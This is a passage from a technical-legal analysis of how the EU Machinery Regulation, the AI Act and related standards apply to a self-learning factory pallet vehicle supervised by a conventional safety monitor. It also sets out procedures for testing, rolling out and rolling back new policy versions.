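The prohibition is conditional, and its condition affects most of the learned limits discussed in the previous section. A learned program that can raise the vehicle's speed limit seems to be prohibited, because a wrong estimate of the brakes could lead to a collision. A program that can only lower the fixed limit is easier to justify, but the manufacturer would still have to show that it does so gradually enough not to endanger a forklift behind the vehicle.

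The policy's network is itself arguably a set of rules that the machine keeps modifying. If those modifications could lead to a hazardous situation, the control system must prevent them. On a vehicle without a monitor, that would rule out almost any learning in operation, because nobody can predict which update will send the vehicle towards a packer. If a monitor reliably keeps every command within safe limits, an update can change the route but should not be able to create the hazard. The regulation does not mention such monitors, but it is difficult to see how a continuously learning vehicle could comply without one.

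### Records, corrections and explanations

TNO wanted machines to log their whole decision-making process, but the European Union adopted a narrower duty. The control system of a machine with self-evolving behaviour must make it possible to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems. The data must remain available for one year after collection, solely to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request.

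On the vehicle, this covers the monitor's decisions if the monitor runs on software. It does not obviously cover the policy's proposals. An investigator would want records of both, because they could learn from the monitor's log that it stopped the vehicle in aisle 7, but not why the policy had started driving there at speed. Storage is not a major obstacle. At ten decisions a second for 16 hours a day, a vehicle makes about 210 million decisions a year, which would take up about 21 gigabytes at 100 bytes each.

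All machines must also log the versions of safety software uploaded after sale, and data about interventions, and keep these records for five years after each upload. "Intervention" probably means someone interfering with the software, as it does elsewhere in the annex, so the monitor's overrides would not count. A policy that updates itself may not count as "safety software" either. A manufacturer could therefore comply and still have no copy of the policy that was controlling the machine on the day of an accident. Saving the policy every night would be an easy precaution.

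It must also be possible "at all times" to correct a self-evolving machine to maintain its inherent safety. TNO's version was about preventing a wrong decision from happening again. An engineer can correct a conventional program by changing the faulty line, but a neural network has no such line, and retraining it to avoid one mistake may alter its behaviour elsewhere. The practical options are to tighten the monitor's limits, go back to an older policy, or stop the machine until someone finds a solution. Whether tightening a monitor maintains "inherent" safety is debatable, since engineers normally use that word for safety achieved by removing hazards through design.

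TNO also wanted machines to explain their actions. Some of its experts objected that a machine that had to explain why it acts could no longer use deep learning. TNO kept the requirement and accepted that some forms of machine learning might have to stay out of industrial machines until people understand them better. It dropped only the word "why", because readers could take it to mean that the machine must truly understand its own reasons, and asked instead for details of the information behind each action. The regulation does use the word in its section on ergonomics, which requires a self-evolving machine, where relevant, to communicate to operators what it is going to do and why, in a way they can understand.

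For the vehicle, a display reading "collecting a pallet for line 3" would probably be enough, although it explains the job but not the policy's choice of aisle. The duty covers "operators", whom the annex defines as people who install, run, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. A packer who works next to the vehicle needs to know which way it will turn, but she is classed as an exposed person. The vehicle must be able to respond to her appropriately, but the duty to communicate its plans does not clearly extend to her.

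### When an outside body has to assess the machine

For most machines, the manufacturer carries out the conformity assessment alone and then applies the CE mark. Annex I lists the exceptions. Part A contains six categories that always require a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for such assessments. Two of the six concern learning:

- safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions
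- machines with such systems built in, where nobody has sold the system separately.

For the second category, the notified body assesses only the learned safety system. If a manufacturer buys a learned safety component that a notified body has already assessed, the machine does not need another assessment merely because it contains that component.

Both categories depend on the phrase "ensuring safety functions". The European Union defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. A policy that chooses routes to deliver pallets faster serves no protective measure. If a conventional scanner, speed limit and brake provide all the protection the risk assessment relies on, the learned policy seems to fall outside Part A, even though it evolves every day.

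That changes if the manufacturer relies on something the policy has learned. Suppose the policy has learned to slow down near people, and the manufacturer uses this to justify a smaller detection field. Slowing down is then a protective measure, and its failure would increase the risk. Mattiuzzo and colleagues drew much the same distinction between the acceptable vehicle and the one with learned speed adjustment. They considered that nobody could yet show the second vehicle to be safe, but the regulation is milder and lets the manufacturer try to convince a notified body.

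A conventional monitor can also need third-party assessment. Part B of the annex includes logic units that ensure safety functions and protective devices that detect people. According to the law firm Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), products in Part B need this assessment only if the manufacturer has not fully applied harmonised standards. These are European standards, and a product that follows them is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover.

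### Does a frozen network count as self-evolving?

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The phrase could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or any machine-learning model, including one that no longer learns.

The ordinary meaning of the words favours the narrow reading. A frozen network that detects people will respond to the same image in the same way next year, so its behaviour doesn't evolve. The introductory paragraphs of the European Union's regulation also exempt software "incapable of learning or evolving", and other parts refer to a learning phase and to evolution during the machine's life.

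The law's purpose better supports the broad reading. The legislators justified outside assessment by pointing to dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. A frozen network is as opaque as one that keeps learning, and it depends as much on its training data. The second half of the exemption also requires that the software be "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". Engineers train a network to recognise people rather than program it in the usual sense, so a frozen network arguably meets only the first half.

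Gowling WLG adopts the broad reading without discussing the alternative. It writes that any machinery using machine learning for safety functions will need certification by a notified body. But in its next point, it says the special requirements apply while the system "adapts and learns", which fits only a system that is still learning.

In *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, the legal scholar Mahler (2024) considers autonomy and self-learning relatively concrete concepts that should be easy to understand technically. His main example of self-learning is reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves with experience. But the concept is probably less clear than he suggests, because his own descriptions of the category vary. He describes it in one place as modules "using learning techniques" to ensure safety functions, which could include a frozen network, and in another as systems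 "with learning capabilities", which suggests that they can still learn.

He also quotes the definition of an AI system in the EU's AI Act of 2024, under which such a system may show adaptiveness "after deployment". The Machinery Regulation has no such qualifier next to "self-evolving". This difference is fairly weak support for the broad reading. It could suggest that lawmakers would have specified learning after sale if they had meant it, but they adopted the Machinery Regulation a year before the AI Act.

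The table shows how much depends on the answer for different versions of the vehicle.

| Where the learning is | Notified body if only learning after sale counts | Notified body if any trained model counts |
|---|---|---|
| Policy keeps learning, monitor is conventional | Not under Part A | Not under Part A |
| Speed limit for protecting people keeps learning | Yes | Yes |
| Frozen network detects people, sold as a separate device | Only if harmonised standards do not fully cover it | Yes |
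| Frozen network detects people, built in by the vehicle's maker | Not under Part A | Yes |

The dispute makes no difference to the vehicle in this example, because its policy evolves on either reading and its safety functions do not learn. For now, it also makes little difference to a separate frozen detector. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, notes that harmonised standards on AI under the regulation are not yet available. The maker of such a detector would therefore struggle to apply standards that fully cover it, and would probably need a notified body on either reading.

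The dispute matters most in the last row. A company that builds its own frozen detector into its own vehicle could assess it without outside help on the narrow reading, but would need a notified body on the broad one. The narrow reading fits the wording somewhat better, but a manufacturer who relies on it risks selling vehicles without a compulsory assessment. Correcting that would cost far more than an unnecessary assessment.

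### The AI Act steps back

Until 27 July 2026, a machine with a learned safety component came under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, which listed machinery among the products to which its requirements for high-risk AI would apply directly. On that date, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force and moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex. The AI Act's rule for classifying systems as high-risk still applies to products in Section B, as do a few provisions on matters such as real-world testing, but its detailed requirements do not apply directly.

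The European Commission must instead add those requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are laws it adopts under powers given by the European Parliament and the Council. These acts must reflect the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, including those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They are due to apply by 2 August 2028.

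The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, though some accounts still give 14 January, the date the Official Journal originally printed. Gowling WLG notes that there is no transition period, although products already on the market under the old directive may remain there. For about eighteen months, the rules on movement space, safety limits and records will apply without the additional requirements for high-risk AI. During that time, manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply with requirements on high-risk AI. EUROGIP describes the change as reorganising duties rather than abolishing them, but adds that its real effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

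It is unclear whether the vehicle's learned policy would count as high-risk AI under the European Union's amended classification rule. Systems used solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as performance optimisation, are not safety components, and this seems to describe a policy that shortens delivery times. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component regardless. The policy's failure would certainly endanger people if the vehicle had no monitor, but it might not if the vehicle had a working one. The amendment does not specify which situation to consider.

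The Commission had interpreted the earlier definition strictly. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the draft guidelines of May 2026 treated a program that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance as a safety component, because its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or a fire. The guidelines did so even though the manufacturer had described the program's purpose as efficiency. By the same logic, a control policy that steers a tonne of goods past pedestrians is a safety component, whatever its reward function contains.

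The vehicle may still fall outside the high-risk category, because classification by this route also requires that the product need third-party assessment, and driverless trucks are in neither part of Annex I. Under the Commission's draft, a manufacturer whose product is listed cannot avoid the high-risk category by applying harmonised standards and assessing the product without a third party, but this does not affect products that were never listed. So the high-risk rules probably cover a vehicle with a learned safety function but not one with a learned policy and a conventional monitor.

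### Technical standards

The regulation sets goals and leaves the engineering to standards, which are voluntary. Documents at this level include ISO's 2021 report on machine learning in machinery and the standard for control systems. DGUV has pointed out that the control systems standard has no requirements for AI.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, is the document closest to the question of monitoring. It distinguishes three uses of AI: inside a safety function, as a tool for developing safety functions, and in equipment that a conventional safety function protects. The learning vehicle belongs to the third group. The report also grades systems by how closely the AI is connected with safety. In the lowest grade, separation and control of behaviour ensure that the AI cannot affect the safety function. In the next, the AI is outside the safety function but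 may still affect it indirectly.

The policy can raise the demand rate, so the higher of the two grades seems more accurate for the vehicle unless the engineers limit that rate. A manufacturer might still choose the lowest grade because the policy cannot change the monitor's settings.

A technical report gives guidance and contains no requirements for a manufacturer to meet. ISO and the IEC have been developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to turn this guidance into requirements. The specification would give assessors requirements to check against, but it would create a presumption of conformity in the EU only if a harmonised European standard adopted its contents.

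ISO 10218:2025, the current standard for industrial robots, includes requirements for robots that share their workspace with people, which ISO used to publish separately. Its limits on speed, separation, force and pressure do not depend on how a program chooses the robot's movements, so a conventional monitor can enforce them on a learned controller as it would on an ordinary one. The standard covers industrial robots and the cells that contain them, so a pallet vehicle without an arm falls under ISO's truck standard instead.

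### Britain, the United States and Japan

Britain has not yet settled how closely it will follow the new EU rules. Between July and October 2025, the government consulted on this and on whether to keep recognising CE-marked machinery. Gowling WLG reads the government's February 2026 response as a sign of significant changes for manufacturers.

The United States has no counterpart to the Machinery Regulation and requires no approval before sale comparable to the notified body's assessment. Federal workplace law places the main duty on the employer, who must keep the workplace free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm and follow specific rules on matters such as machine guarding and industrial trucks. Voluntary standards provide much of the detail, including the American robot standard, R15.06, which is based on ISO 10218. If a vehicle's policy learns a dangerous short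 cut, the employer's legal position depends largely on whether the hazard was recognised and whether there was a feasible way to reduce it. A log of daily protective stops beside the packing tables would make it hard for the employer to argue that nobody knew about the hazard.

Japan also regulates mainly through the employer. Its safety ordinance requires a fence or an equivalent measure where touching an industrial robot in operation could harm a worker. Since 2013, official guidance has allowed people and robots to share a space without a fence if a risk assessment shows that contact poses no danger, or if the robot meets the relevant ISO standards. The rule covers machines with a manipulator arm, so the pallet vehicle would come under more general duties. The employer's risk assessment describes the movements a robot arm made at the time, which is a problem if the arm keeps learning.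 A fixed limit on speed and force would keep the assessment useful after those movements change.

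## When does learning require a new safety assessment?

A safety assessment remains valid as long as its assumptions are true. The transport vehicle needs a new assessment only when something it learns makes an assumption false, but then it needs one even if it has never touched anyone. Mattiuzzo and colleagues state the general principle that, throughout its life, a machine must not present a greater risk than its manufacturer accepted before selling it.

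Wolny and colleagues apply the same rule to each step of a written safety argument. For example, the claim that the vehicle will stop before reaching a standing packer assumes that its brakes still work well enough. They concede that little empirical evidence supports the value of safety arguments, but this point is a matter of logic.

The size of a change to the policy is a poor guide to whether the vehicle needs a new safety assessment. Retraining can change every parameter in the network without changing the vehicle's routes, while a slight adjustment can send it on a new route past the packing tables.

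### Assumptions as measurable conditions

An assumption such as "the aisle is quiet" has to be turned into a number before anyone can check it. The table does this for the vehicle, with figures a designer might choose.

| Assumption | What to measure | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle stays where somebody has assessed the hazards | Position | Aisles 1 to 8 only |
| It can stop within its detection field | Speed | At most 1.36 m/s |
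| The brakes are strong enough | Deceleration, tested every 5,000 journeys | At least 1.0 m/s² |
| People seldom meet the vehicle | Encounters in each aisle | At most 4 an hour |
| The protective stop seldom has to act | Stops in the monitor's log | At most 15 a month for the fleet |

More than four encounters an hour counts as frequent exposure, which raises the required performance level of the protective stop from c to d even if nothing else changes.

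The monitor enforces the first two conditions, so learning cannot break them while the monitor works, but it does not enforce the other three. A policy can wear out the brakes, send the machine down busy aisles and cause a stop every hour without exceeding any limit on speed or position, so somebody has to watch these figures and act on them. A warning level set short of each limit helps, such as 1.1 metres per second squared for the brakes. A separate camera should count the people, since the scanner may miss some.

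### What the manufacturer foresaw

EU law treats a change after sale differently depending on whether the manufacturer foresaw it. According to the introductory paragraphs of the EU's Machinery Regulation, the original risk assessment should cover software updates the manufacturer expects and risks from an intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. For example, a vehicle sold to find its own routes in aisles 1 to 8 is working as described when it takes a new route there.

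Under Article 3, an unforeseen change can be a substantial modification only if it also creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

The introductory paragraphs describe the second condition more loosely, as a need for "new significant protective measures". A learned route that requires a second scanner wired into the stop circuit meets both versions. If a lower speed limit in the existing monitor is enough, the looser version might still apply, but the article does not seem to, because nobody has added a guard or a device. The article is the binding text, so whether a change is substantial depends largely on the remedy. Even a change that doubles the risk may fall outside the definition if a technician can fix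 the problem by lowering the speed limit.

Anyone who makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified machine, including carrying out a new conformity assessment and declaring, on their sole responsibility, that the machine complies. A factory that modifies its driverless trucks can do the assessment itself, because they are not on the regulation's list of machines with special procedures. If the vehicle is part of a larger installation, the factory need not repeat tests on machines that the change does not affect. The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who become the manufacturer if they make any modification that might affect compliance.

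Manufacturers have some choice in how much they foresee. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) calls the scope of the first assessment a strategic choice, because it determines who bears the burden of later ones. The report comes from the think tank CERRE, whose members Apple and Microsoft supported or advised the project. It concerns the AI Act, but the same choice exists here. A manufacturer could declare that the vehicle may learn any route in the factory, past any number of people. Hardly any new route would then be unforeseen, but the manufacturer would have to protect people on all of them from the first day. A narrower description would make the first assessment cheaper, but the vehicle would be more likely to later learn a route the manufacturer had not foreseen.

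A manufacturer gains little by foreseeing a change without assessing it. The change would not count as a substantial modification, but the original risk assessment would be incomplete, which is itself a breach.

### Changes that nobody carried out

Suppose the vehicle learns by itself to turn so sharply that stacks tip over. The manufacturer did not foresee this, and the remedy is a tilt sensor wired into the stop circuit. The definition of a substantial modification seems to fit, because it covers changes "by physical or digital means" and does not require a person to make them. But the duty to reassess falls on the natural or legal person who carries out the modification, and a vehicle is neither. On a literal reading, that article could leave nobody responsible for a substantial modification.

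Other parts of the European Union's text narrow this gap. The control system must prevent the machine from making dangerous changes to itself, so a vehicle that made such a change through learning probably did not comply when the manufacturer sold it. Once the manufacturer has reason to believe that the vehicle did not comply, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it. If the vehicle poses a risk to health or safety, the manufacturer must also inform the national authorities. These duties apply whether or not anybody "carried out" the change.

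However, the manufacturer first has to find out about the problem. The regulation requires it to test samples of machines already on the market only where the risks make this appropriate. If the factory sweeps up the fallen boxes and reports nothing, the manufacturer may not learn about the problem for months. A sales contract could solve this by requiring the factory to send the manufacturer its stop counts and brake test results.

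The manufacturer should probably be responsible for whatever its learning program produces under the conditions it specified, because it chose to sell a machine that learns. The factory should probably be responsible for its own deliberate changes, such as rewriting the reward, extending the map or raising a limit. Because a person made those changes, the article on substantial modification can apply as usual.

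CERRE finds a similar difficulty in the AI Act, which gives the provider's duties to any company that changes an AI system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. CERRE considers this rule a poor fit for systems whose effective purpose emerges from their own behaviour, since nobody deliberately chose that purpose, and suggests that the authorities may need to issue guidance.

### A procedure for new versions

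These questions are easier to settle if somebody can show which policy was running and how it differed from the assessed one. So the first step is to save each version of the policy with its date, the data it learned from and the monitor's settings at the time. A network with a million weights takes about 4 megabytes, so a year of nightly copies fits into 1.5 gigabytes. EU law already requires a machine to collect evidence of modifications to its software or configuration, though the requirement may not cover a network's weights.

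Before a new version drives among people, it should go through a fixed set of scenarios in simulation, with a few repeated on an empty floor. In one, a packer steps out from behind a rack, and in another, a forklift brakes ahead of the vehicle. Running the simulated scenarios again with the monitor switched off shows how far the policy relies on it. Software companies already automate this kind of testing. Van der Zwaan, whose company sells test suites, describes tests that start whenever somebody changes a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. For learned policies, engineers should also hold back some scenarios for the final check only, because if they keep choosing the version with the best score, the policy will gradually become tuned to the test scenarios.

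A new version can pass every test scenario and still behave differently in ordinary traffic, so the engineers also need to compare its behaviour statistically with the assessed version's. Suppose the assessed version came within a metre of a person in 40 of 1,000 encounters, and the new one does so in 60 of 1,000. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in 25, so the new version probably comes this close to people more often.

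Each new version must be compared with the last assessed version rather than with the previous night's. If each nightly version may be 2 per cent faster than the one before, the vehicle can be 81 per cent faster after 30 nights without failing a check.

Small samples can also mislead. After one night with 30 encounters, a comparison will rarely find a significant difference, even where there is one. The engineers should therefore require enough data to rule out an unacceptable rate of close passes. If the vehicle makes no close pass in 30 encounters, the true rate could still be about 10 per cent, but after 1,000 encounters without one, it is unlikely to exceed 0.3 per cent.

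The new version has to drive to collect those 1,000 encounters, so it is released in stages. At first the old policy can keep driving while the new one only proposes commands, and the monitor counts how many of those commands it would have rejected. This is safe, but it cannot show how people would react to the new policy. Next, one vehicle out of ten uses the new version for a week, and the other nine serve as a comparison group. If protective stops become more frequent on all ten vehicles, the likely cause is the floor or the people on it.

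If a condition fails at any stage, the vehicle should automatically return to the last assessed version, and park if the condition still fails. This return also needs testing beforehand, because the older version may not account for a rack that has moved since, and returning to it does not restore brakes that the newer version has worn down.

When a condition fails, a reassessment is needed only if returning to the old version does not resolve the failure or if the factory wants to keep the new behaviour. The designer then re-examines the broken assumption and everything that depends on it. If the result is acceptable, the new version becomes the reference for later comparisons.

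### Checking after every learning step

Part of this procedure resembles the check that Mattiuzzo and colleagues require after each optimisation step. They require it only for the vehicle with learned speed adjustment, but it is a sensible precaution for other learning machines too.

The obvious time to check a batch update is after the manufacturer has finished the new version and before anyone uses it, when the tests can run overnight.

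A continuously learning policy leaves no such pause. Suppose it updates itself once a minute for 16 hours a day, producing 960 versions, and the set of scenarios takes 20 minutes to run. More computing power could make it possible to test every version, but by the time the first result arrives, the vehicle has gone through 20 newer ones. The statistical comparison is even less practical, because no version lasts long enough to encounter more than a few people.

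The engineers can avoid this by letting a copy of the policy learn while the vehicle drives with a frozen version. Each night they test the copy and, if it passes, install it. This turns continuous learning into nightly batch updates. The vehicle adapts to a blocked aisle the next day instead of within minutes, which seems a minor drawback on most factory floors.

If the factory chooses to let its machines learn minute by minute, only the monitor is fast enough to check each new version, and the conditions on brakes, encounters and stops can fail gradually over many versions.

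### Changes approved in advance

Makers of medical devices have a similar problem, because a program that reads scans may improve with every hospital's data. In December 2022, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve a plan for future changes together with the device. FDA guidance asks for three parts in this "predetermined change control plan": a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A manufacturer that follows the approved plan does not need a new submission for each change. The FDA recommends that the planned changes be few, and specific enough to verify.

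A plan for the vehicle might allow nightly retraining for aisles 1 to 8 with the same sensors, and list the scenarios every version must pass and the thresholds it must meet. It would not cover a new camera or a second building. The main difference is that the FDA reviews a medical plan, whereas the manufacturer of a pallet vehicle with a conventional monitor would normally both write and approve its own.

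A plan can also overlook effects on other machines. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one program estimates how risky an operation is for each patient, and a second program uses the estimate to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first program's provider recalibrates it under a pre-declared plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarms may then become less reliable, even though the second program has not changed. On the factory floor, a vehicle that delivers pallets faster, while staying within its plan, could bring more packers into the aisle where another vehicle turns.

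The AI Act has its own rule for pre-approved changes. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the provider must also have assessed those changes. CERRE takes "determined in advance" to mean that what the system learns must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. This is more workable than expecting the provider to list every route a vehicle might learn.

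This rule, in Article 43(4) of the AI Act, does not apply to machinery. The European Union's amendment of July 2026 did not change the rule, but Article 43 is not among the few provisions of the Act that still apply to machinery. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an unofficial guide that reproduces the amendment, shows that Article 43 is also not among the requirements that the European Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation.

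The requirements that the Commission must carry over include technical documentation, which under the AI Act describes changes determined in advance, and quality management, which includes procedures for handling modifications. A manufacturer of a high-risk machine might therefore have to document its planned changes without getting the AI Act's exemption for them. The manufacturer would lose little, because the Machinery Regulation's definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned.

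### Three changes in the vehicle

Suppose the vehicle finds a route through aisle 5 that takes 50 seconds instead of 60. The aisle is inside the approved area, people meet the vehicle there about twice an hour, and protective stops have not increased. Every condition holds, so the factory saves the version and carries on. Legally, this counts as evolution that the manufacturer foresaw. The brakes will wear sooner, because the vehicle can now make up to 20 per cent more journeys a day. A monthly brake test might therefore come too late, but a test every 5,000 journeys would come sooner as the vehicle makes more journeys.

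The factory then sets up packing tables in aisle 7, and the policy learns a route through the new workplace. The position limit does not prevent this, because aisle 7 was already on the map. Encounters there rise to 20 an hour, five times the permitted number. The factory should immediately close the aisle to the vehicle in the monitor's map. Going back to the last assessed policy would not be enough, since that policy may use aisle 7 too. If the factory wants to use the route, somebody has to reassess it. The protective stop will then need level d or e instead of c, which probably means new hardware.

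It is hard to tell whether this is a substantial modification. The tables raised the risk, but putting up a table does not modify the vehicle. The vehicle's software changed, but the manufacturer had foreseen that it would learn new routes. The factory cannot wait for lawyers to settle the question, because an assumption has failed and, as an employer, it has to protect the packers either way.

The third change is in protective stops, which rose from 10 in the fleet's last month with the assessed policy to 20 in its first month with a new one, above the assessed limit of 15 a month. If nothing had changed, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance of 20 or more of the 30 stops falling in the second month, so something probably has. It is less certain that the long-term rate is above the limit, because a fleet that averages 15 stops a month would still have 20 or more in about one month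 out of eight.

The factory can return to the assessed policy in minutes, and should do so rather than spend several months finding out why the stops increased. If the stops fall back to about 10, the new policy was probably the cause. The engineers can retrain it, perhaps with a higher penalty for overrides, and no reassessment is necessary while the old policy drives. If the stops stay near 20, the people or the floor have changed. The assumption is then false for the old policy too, so the designer has to repeat the risk assessment with the higher demand rate.

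A doubling from 3 stops to 6 would require much less. Six is well within the limit, and chance alone would put six or more of the nine stops in the later period about a quarter of the time. The factory should note the increase and check the next month's count.
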